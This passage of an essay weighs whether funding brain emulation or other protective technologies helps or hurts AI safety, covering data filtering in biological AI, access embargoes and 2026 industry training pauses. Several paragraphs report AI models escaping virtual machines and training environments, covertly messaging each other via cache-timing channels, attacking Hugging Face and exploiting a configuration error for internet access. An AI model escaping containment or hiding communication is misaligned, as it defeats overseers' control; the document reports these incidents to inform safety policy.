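The measurements may also be infeasible. Expansion microscopy might show which receptors each neuron carries if technicians could label every receptor type with its own combination of fluorescent tags. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* calls this labeling the step most likely to fail, because there may be no way to label enough types of protein. Technicians could wash out one set of tags and add another, but repeated washing may degrade the tissue. A researcher told MIT's McGovern Institute that there is also no scientific consensus on how accurate a copy has to be.

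One reply to Byrnes suggests skipping most of the neuroscience. Researchers would film mice in a laboratory full of sensors and train a neural network to make a digital mouse behave like the real ones. They would later train a second network to predict the first network's parameters from brain scans. This would be copying without understanding, but it depends on the same machine learning that makes critics doubt whether an emulation would remain human.

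Critics also object that, even if copying works, a team that can copy a whole brain could copy a small piece of cortex well before that, and so could anyone else with the same tools. An AI company would gain less from a piece that nobody understands, but a team that refuses to learn how the brain works is more likely to fail.

Strict copying reduces the harm from a push that can't put emulation first, but it may also prevent a push from succeeding when it otherwise could. Suppose copying lowers *k* from 0.3 to 0.05 but raises the chance of stalling from 50% to 90%. A five-year push then brings AGI forward by three months instead of a year and a half. With a two-year gap, it puts emulation first 10% of the time instead of 50%. Using the earlier values of ten points for having emulation first and one for each lost year, the copying project reduces risk by 0.75 points on average, compared with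 3.5 for the ordinary project. With an 18-year gap, neither project changes the order, and copying does a sixth of the harm.

### Keeping the work secret

A single large project might do all the research itself and publish nothing until it had a working emulation, so that AI engineers could not use its findings before then. In the best case, *k* would be close to zero even if the team learned exactly how the brain learns.

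The secret would be hard to keep for long enough. If a project works out how the brain functions and builds an emulation, Byrnes expects at most a couple of years before somebody else builds brain-inspired AGI. A project that began today would have to stay secret for far longer, since *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts human emulation without AGI's help in the mid-2040s at the earliest.

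A longer secret stage gives findings more chances to leak, and the effect can be roughly estimated. Suppose the project employs 200 people and a tenth of them leave each year. Over a twenty-year secret stage, 400 people would take some knowledge of the work elsewhere. If each had a 1% chance of passing on a crucial finding, the chance that at least one would do so is 98%. If each had a 0.1% chance, it is still 33%. Over a two-year secret stage, only 40 people would leave, and the chances would fall to 33% and 4%. The real risk may be higher, because companies such as Flourish have good reason to hire people who leave.

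One way to shorten the secret stage is to finish a human connectome first. The closed project would then only have to work out how the brain functions and collect whatever the scan had missed. This might still take a long time, because memories might depend on something the connectome does not record, or be hard to convert into a format a computer program can use.

Recruitment would also be awkward, because hiring 200 people would take a large share of such a small field. Its researchers are spread across academic laboratories, according to Schons, and their colleagues would notice when they stopped publishing. A closed team would also lose outsiders who might spot its mistakes. Critics of emulation research think the same problem affects secret work on AI alignment, which may be too hard for a small isolated group. Secrecy can therefore reduce how much a push speeds up emulation, as well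 as how much it speeds up AGI.

Even a project that leaks no technical details may reveal that brain emulation is feasible. Its backers would probably want to see a working mouse emulation before they spent tens of billions of dollars on a human one. If news of it got out, other groups would know that the approach worked and could more easily raise money to try it themselves. The scanning would also be hard to hide if it needed thousands of microscopes.

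### Leaving data out of AI training

Someone who wants superintelligence before dangerous biotechnology would need to weaken a different pull, that of AI progress on biotechnology. In the earlier example, superintelligence came first if the push to advance it brought the biotechnology forward by one year, but not by four. AI developers might reduce that pull by keeping knowledge of dangerous biology out of their models.

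Some developers already limit what their biological AI models learn or predict about viruses. *Protein Set Transformer*, a paper on a model for studying viruses, gives several examples. The developers of Evo, an AI model trained on DNA, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded viral sequences and select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that the US specially regulates. The public website for AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold 2, blocks predictions for certain viral proteins. The developers of Protein Set Transformer kept human viruses in their data. They judged the risk to be low, partly because human viruses made up only 0.2% of the viruses and the training did not use information about which hosts a virus infects.

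Leaving data out of a model's training can weaken wanted abilities along with unwanted ones. Evo 2 was trained on about nine trillion DNA base pairs, excluding viruses that can infect human cells. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Benjamin Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026), this made the model worse at predicting human viruses. That was the purpose, but it presumably also makes Evo 2 less useful for vaccine research. Many other abilities can remain when the training data is restricted. Evo 1.5, described in *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*, was trained only on DNA from bacteria, archaea, the viruses that infect them, and plasmids (small loops of DNA that microbes exchange), yet researchers could still use it to design new genes that worked.

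In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a direct test on language models. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and, for some of them, filtered out documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8–9% of documents. For the final phase of training, they also tried having a second program check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed from about 9% to 5%. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation required.

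The standard test of what the models knew had four choices per question, and a program could score 46% just by picking the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which a model rated each answer separately, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects. They also stayed ignorant through up to 10,000 steps of further training intended to undo the filtering, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

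A filtered model could still use dangerous information that somebody gave it, and no combination of safeguards stopped every attack the team tried. The models were also small, and the test measured knowledge related to biological threats rather than the ability to carry out an attack. A much more capable AI might work out some of the missing facts from the rest of its training data, which would be a serious problem for anyone relying on filtering all the way to superintelligence.

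It is also hard to know which data to leave out. Trump and colleagues warn that large collections of genomes from unregulated organisms may make a model more capable even if no single genome is dangerous. How much AI advances biotechnology also depends on the least careful developer. If nine companies filter their data and a tenth releases an equally capable model trained on unfiltered data, people can use the tenth company's model, and nobody can recall every copy once the public has downloaded it.

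### Restricting who can use a capable model

A company can also keep a model's dangerous abilities and limit who has access to them. Trump and colleagues use the term "embargo window" for the period between a developer's discovery that a model is worrying and the model's wide release. Their main example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is very good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic first gave it to roughly 50 partners, who by the company's account found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and then to about 150 more organisations. The restriction worked as a small case of differential technology development because defenders could start repairs before attackers had the same tool.

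Biologists could use an embargo in a similar way. Companies that make custom DNA check whether orders contain dangerous sequences, and AI that designs proteins can make this screening harder. If the companies get early access to a new model, they can improve their screening before everyone else can use the model. OpenAI has begun offering trusted groups this kind of early access through a programme called Rosalind Biodefense.

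An American executive order on cybersecurity, issued in June 2026, set up a voluntary channel for developers to give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. Trump and colleagues think 30 days is a useful period for software but a poor guide for biology, where assessing a model may take weeks or months. They would end an embargo when specific work is finished, such as an audit or an update to DNA screening. They also note that the relevant experts are spread across hospitals, universities, public-health laboratories and DNA companies in many countries, so a small circle of trusted users would leave out much of that expertise. A company could also use the embargo to protect its own market. Giving more people access improves the preparation but increases the risk that someone will leak or misuse the model.

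An embargo by one company delays access only until competitors release something comparable. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that models anyone can download tended to trail the best closed models by six to twelve months. If the lag is still about that long, an embargo gives defenders perhaps a year. That is enough time to improve a screening program, but not to change which of two technologies arrives first when they are several years apart.

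Companies can combine restricted access with filtered training data. A company could train its model without the dangerous knowledge and connect it to a biological database only for trusted users, since a filtered model can still use information it is given. This works only while the company keeps control of the model.

### What each approach needs

All these methods require some mixture of knowledge, control and time. The table separates withholding data from restricting access because they need different things.

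| Approach | Knowledge of which part is dangerous | Control over who uses it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding only connectomics | A correct theory of what a wiring map reveals | Little, if the theory is right | A few years for small mammals, decades for humans |
| Copying without understanding | Little, if the team really extracts no principles | Over the copying tools and any copied pieces | Probably longer than emulation with understanding |
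| Keeping the work secret | None, since everything stays secret | Over all staff, data and suppliers | About twenty years, or a few if only the final stage is secret |
| Leaving data out of AI training | A good list of what to exclude | Over every developer of capable models | From the next model trained until superintelligence arrives |
| Restricting access | A test that detects dangerous abilities | Over users and copies of the model | Perhaps a year |

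Brain research is harder to steer than biological AI because it is harder to know what to exclude. Governments keep lists of dangerous pathogens, which give developers of biological AI a reasonable starting point, even if the lists miss some. No similar list exists for brain research. Until someone discovers how the cortex learns, it is hard to say which measurements would reveal it.

A funder who supports only connectomics is therefore relying on a theory that the maps could overturn. If the wiring did reveal a learning rule, AI companies would already have Marblestone and Payne's open maps. Keeping the maps secret would protect against that mistake, but it would also withhold them from most of the alignment researchers they were meant to help.

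## How coupling changes the advice

A funder who cannot advance one technology without also advancing another has to decide whether to advance either. That decision depends largely on the kind of coupling between them.

### Advice for each kind of coupling

If the unwanted technology is a precursor of the wanted one, it will arrive first no matter how much anyone spends. Pushing for the wanted technology then makes sense only if the builders can keep control of the precursor until the wanted one is ready. For example, partial brain emulations are precursors of whole brain emulation, and containing them might take about twenty years of secrecy, which few funders should count on.

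A push for the preferred technology has a better chance when the dangerous one is a by-product of the research. It can still succeed if the gap between the two technologies is small, or if the funder can leave out the research that yields the by-product. A grant for emulation could pay for microscopes and tissue stains but exclude experiments on how synapses change during learning. The funder has to decide on these exclusions before the work starts, because nobody can take back a learning rule once it is public.

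When two technologies share an input, funders who want one of them to arrive first should spend their money on the inputs that only it uses. A rough test is whether an AI company would buy the result. It would buy almost any improvement in chips, but hardly any improvement in staining brain tissue.

If AI is a tool that will eventually do most of the remaining work on the wanted technology, early money is best spent on slow steps that AI will not speed up. For emulation, the 2026 estimate of how long it would take after AGI suggests that building microscopes and mapping a mouse brain in advance would save little time, even though they seem to be steps of this kind. Both could be done while researchers work out how neurons change, which takes longer and is very hard to do early. A mouse map made now might also lack molecular details that later turn out to matter.

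Preparation looks more useful when the tool speeds up the unwanted technology. AI may help people design dangerous pathogens, and it will help others design vaccines against them. It will help much less with building vaccine factories or stockpiling protective equipment, so those are worth paying for early.

Emulation and AI are coupled in all four ways, so the most restrictive advice should usually prevail. A harmless grant for microscopes does nothing to offset the effect of publishing a learning rule.

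### Bostrom's conditions for promoting emulation

Bostrom did not recommend emulation to everyone. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he thinks promoting it looks better to someone who:

- is pessimistic that people will solve the problem of controlling AI;
- worries little about brain-inspired AI, a second transition, or a world with several competing powers;
- expects emulation and AI to arrive at nearly the same time;
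- wants superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late.

Pessimism about controlling AGI is a weaker reason to push for emulation than it looks, because it also makes failure more harmful. If getting emulation first removes ten percentage points of risk and each lost year adds one, the five-year push that brings AGI forward by a year and a half needs a 15% chance of success. Someone twice as worried about AGI might double both numbers, which leaves the threshold at 15%. It falls only for a pessimist who also thinks extra time would not help much. If a lost year adds just 0.2 points and getting emulation first still removes ten, a 3% chance is enough.

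Coupling bears most directly on the second condition. Anyone who worries little about brain-inspired AI is betting that the pull fraction is low. Bostrom also had reasons to think that the second transition, from emulations to more advanced AI, might be fairly mild. Emulated people would already be fast and numerous, and the group that made them might be far enough ahead to develop AI undisturbed. But that lead would be short if the group had published how the brain learns, because others could soon use those findings to build brain-inspired AI.

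The second and third conditions are also hard to meet together, because a stall in present AI methods would bring the two dates closer together but make AI companies more eager to get the brain's learning rules. As for the last condition, any pull brings superintelligence forward, which matters to someone who already fears it will come very early.

Katja Grace, who wrote the summary, warns briefly about brittle arguments because Bostrom's chapter relies on many detailed lines of reasoning. If a case for emulation needs six independent steps and each has an 80% chance of being right, the whole case has a 26% chance of being right. Under the same assumptions, the critics' four-step argument against emulation research would have a 41% chance. A funder should therefore give more weight to conclusions that need few steps. One example is the conclusion that a five-year push cannot close an 18-year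 gap, because it holds for any pull fraction.

### Putting protections first

Ranking whole technologies requires knowing roughly when each will arrive, often decades ahead. Ranking a danger against the protections from it is usually easier. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues took this approach in *Differential Technology Development* (2022), which distinguishes three kinds of protection. Safety technologies make a dangerous technology itself less harmful, defensive technologies limit the damage it can do, and substitutes offer similar benefits at lower risk. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for a related programme, which he calls defensive acceleration, in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). It would speed up technologies that favour defenders, such as air filtering against epidemics.

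The gaps are often much shorter. If companies that sell custom DNA need six months to prepare their screening for a new AI model, delaying the model's release by six months is enough to have the screening ready first.

Protections can also be coupled to the dangers. Safety technologies are the most exposed to this coupling because their developers work on the dangerous technology itself. AI companies often argue that they must build better systems to learn how to align them. Nielsen accepts this for the narrow problem of aligning a particular system, but he expects the same work to lead to much more capable systems that nobody has aligned.

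Defences may depend on the danger in another way, because testing them can require the dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how teams of the company's strongest models try to break out of its isolated training systems. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that these agents escaped from virtual machines, which are meant to separate them from the underlying computer. They also sent each other messages by changing data in a processor's memory cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses and disclosed them to others. The exercise improved its defences, but it needed models that were good at breaking through them.

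Brain emulation has been proposed as a substitute for AGI, but the main objection to it is its by-products. So a technology may not be safe to fund just because it is a substitute.

People also disagree about what counts as a protection. Nielsen considers vaccines clearly protective on balance, but a country could develop one as part of a plan for biological warfare. Some people see technologies for cooling the climate as a defence against global warming, but Bostrom has warned against versions that would let one person alter the climate, and the climate scientist Alan Robock has warned that such cooling could disrupt the Indian monsoon. In 2002 Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, while Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Nielsen recommends that independent people from different backgrounds regularly reassess such judgements.

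Some protections rely very little on the dangerous technology. Nielsen suggests a website that would investigate and record AI accidents, much as an existing site tracks retracted scientific papers. It is hard to see how that would make AGI arrive sooner. When two protections promise similar benefits, a funder should prefer the one from which AI developers would learn less.

### Slowing the leading technology

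Protections can also get ahead of the dangerous technology if its developers wait for them. AI companies waited several times in 2026, though never for long.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August, after an unreleased model had escaped the environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's own post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, attributes the pause to its agents' attack on the AI-sharing site Hugging Face and to early evidence that its next model might reach the company's critical level of hacking ability. Chinese business journalist 刘 (2026) reported in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that training aimed at releasing the newest models stopped for two weeks, and that the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI also estimated that monitoring its models took about 20% as much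 computing power as running them. A protection that uses that much computing power slows the dangerous technology a little by itself.

OpenAI stopped again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, so the halt lasted less than a month.

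The longest delay came in the autumn, when Anthropic put off pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, from November until at least January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). The company continued smaller-scale research, which will recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving models to making them safer, fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

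These pauses show that companies will sometimes slow down at a real cost. But if AGI were built in 2030, emulation would arrive 18 years later, and six weeks is less than 1% of that gap. The pauses were also meant to get particular safeguards ready before the next model, and a few weeks can be enough for that.

A company acting alone cannot delay AGI by much more than its lead over the next developer. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. So even a joint American halt might delay AGI by only about a year. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its September pause hurt its competitive position.

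Outsiders also have trouble checking a company's account. 刘 notes that some readers suspected a safety pause could be an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. There has been some independent scrutiny, though. Two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems.

Amodei now wants Congress to require AI companies to slow down. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a longer Chinese version of the same news article, describes his proposal for an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Regulators could extend this period considerably. If AGI is four model generations away, a 90-day delay for each would add about a year. OpenAI proposes a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limit would rise as safety methods improve, but OpenAI does not explain what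 would happen to a company that exceeded it.

Competition law could treat an agreement between companies to slow down as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. The head of Nvidia, which sells chips to all these companies, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down. Buterin went further than Amodei in a 2025 update to his essay, saying he would favour a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years if milder rules proved insufficient.

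For most funders, slowing AGI is a better way to gain preparation time than pushing a rival technology, because even a partial slowdown helps. But slowing AGI cannot make emulation arrive first unless every serious developer halts work for decades.

### Emulation research during a long halt

Some people think emulation research is worthwhile mainly during such a halt. Emulation would no longer have to arrive before AGI, and it could give the halt a purpose, since a trustworthy emulated person might help work out how to end it safely. Supporters add that progress would be easy to check. Ordinary scientists could test whether an emulated mouse behaves like a real one, whereas people trying to raise human intelligence genetically would have to wait years to see how the children turned out.

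One supporter also argues that the by-products would make little difference, because AI companies will reach superintelligence anyway if there is no halt, and nobody could use what emulation researchers publish if there is a complete ban on AI research.

Critics reply that emulation research is AGI research. A few people working out a learning rule on ordinary computers are harder for inspectors to find than a large data centre. Each new idea of that sort makes AGI easier to build in secret, and emulation projects would have official approval to look for such ideas. Critics also point out that an emulation could rescue the situation only if it had some decisive ability that AI still lacked, and building one means putting that ability into a computer. Before researchers finish, somebody else could take their emulated mouse or monkey cortex, enlarge it and train it for another purpose.

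A supporter answers that an AI built from an emulated chimpanzee would probably share more of our values than one built from a language model. But someone building an AI from the emulated cortex wouldn't need to keep the parts of the brain that make the animal sociable.

Suppose the halt has a 5% chance of collapsing each year and emulation would take 20 years. The halt then has a 36% chance of lasting long enough. If a push shortened the work to 15 years without affecting the halt, that chance would rise to 46%. If the push's published findings also raised the yearly chance of collapse to 7%, the chance of the halt lasting long enough would instead fall to 34%. The push breaks even when the yearly chance of collapse is about 6.6%, so it helps only if it adds less than about 1.6 percentage points a year.

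Whether it would add more depends on how much research a halt can stop. Some supporters of connectomics doubt that governments could suppress basic AI research everywhere. They say that no country stops basic research that might make uranium enrichment cheap, and that an American attempt to control exports of an algorithm failed in practice and in court. They also expect researchers inventing new kinds of AI to sincerely present their work as a safer alternative to language models. Critics agree that nobody can stop people thinking, but they believe a treaty, together with professional norms and social stigma, could make researchers reluctant to share dangerous ideas and so delay AGI considerably. Publicly funded emulation research would weaken those norms, which is perhaps the best argument against pursuing it during a halt unless one closed project can do the work.

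### How much acceleration is acceptable?

The same debate in 2026 raised the more general question of how much speeding up AGI is acceptable in exchange for knowledge that would make it safer.

Supporters of connectomics think speeding up AGI should count heavily against a research project but not rule it out. A rule against any acceleration, they argue, would forbid almost every publication on alignment, including some that critics have written. They would judge research by whether AGI developers need the knowledge it produces. If developers need it, someone will find it before AGI arrives anyway, so publishing it early gains little safety. Supporters would rather study what goals to give an AI, because developers can largely ignore that work while they make AI better at achieving goals. Some of this research also takes decades, so even if wiser people finish it later, they will have better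 data if somebody starts now.

Critics are less confident that anyone can pick the exceptions. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that safety researchers who publicly studied how AGI might work sped up AI without solving alignment. Critics compare a funder looking for exceptions to a used-car buyer who cannot tell good cars from bad and should shop elsewhere, even if the lot may have a bargain. Supporters answer that past failures justify suspicion but do not remove the need to examine the particular case, just as failed prophecies of doom do not prove that no disaster will ever happen.

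Critics and supporters also disagree about how valuable a delay would be. One critic values it more, thinking AGI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away and hoping that people with enhanced intelligence will use those years to solve alignment. A leading supporter thinks such people would also be better at building AGI, so the balance between alignment research and AGI research would stay roughly the same.

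Part of this dispute is about how much lost preparation time a given reduction in risk can justify. If a lost year of preparation adds one percentage point of risk, then a project that lowers the risk by 0.1 points is worth doing as long as it brings AGI forward by less than about five weeks. Critics object that funders underestimate how much their projects speed up AGI. Suppose these estimates have typically been too low by a factor of ten. A project expected to bring AGI forward by five days would really bring it forward by about seven weeks and fail the test, while one expected to bring it forward by a single day would still pass. Correcting the estimates this way takes the poor record seriously without ruling out every project in advance. Nobody has measured the right factor, and someone who thinks it is a hundred will reject nearly everything.

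### A $100 million request

Suppose a team that wants to emulate a human brain asks a foundation for $100 million. Over five years, the team would improve microscopes, map a mouse brain, measure how synapses change during learning, and publish everything.

The grant has essentially no chance of putting emulation first. The gap is at least 18 years if AGI arrives in 2030, and the grant's $100 million is only 0.5% of a $20 billion programme. The grant might still shorten the wait for emulation after AGI by about nine days, but it would also bring AGI forward by a little under a day. The earlier AGI probably does more harm than the nine days do good, so the foundation should decline.

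The funder could instead ask the team to drop the synapse measurements and spend the money mapping the brain circuits behind social behaviour in small mammals, much as Marblestone and Payne propose. If this also brings AGI forward by 0.002 years, and each lost year adds one percentage point of risk, the grant has to reduce the risk by only 0.002 percentage points, or one in 50,000, to break even.

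That calculation leaves out the possibility that the maps reveal how the cortex learns and save AI companies a year. If the maps lower the risk by 0.1 points, the grant is worthwhile as long as the chance of that is below about 10%. If they lower it by only 0.01 points, the chance has to be below 0.8%. The foundation might reasonably be confident that the chance is below 10% but not that it is below 0.8%, so it should press the team to explain what alignment researchers would do with the maps.

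Different answers to a few questions would change one verdict or both:

| What the foundation might learn | Full emulation project | Mapping only |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is unlikely before 2050, and other funders have committed tens of billions of dollars to emulation | Consider it, if the pull fraction is low | Fund it; there is time to use the maps |
| Governments have agreed a halt that should last decades | Fund it only as a closed project | Fund it, unless the maps would help people evade the halt |
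| An AI company already knows how the cortex learns but has not yet built AGI | Consider it, if emulation could be finished in time | Fund it only if the maps would be ready in time |
| A lost year of preparation adds less than about 0.15 points of risk | Slightly worthwhile, though other uses of the money may be better | The case gets stronger |
| Wiring maps reveal learning rules | Decline | Decline |

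Before it decides, the foundation can get some evidence on the last row by asking people who have seriously looked for a learning rule in the MICrONS map of mouse cortex. If they have found nothing, a larger map of the same kind is less likely to contain a surprise.
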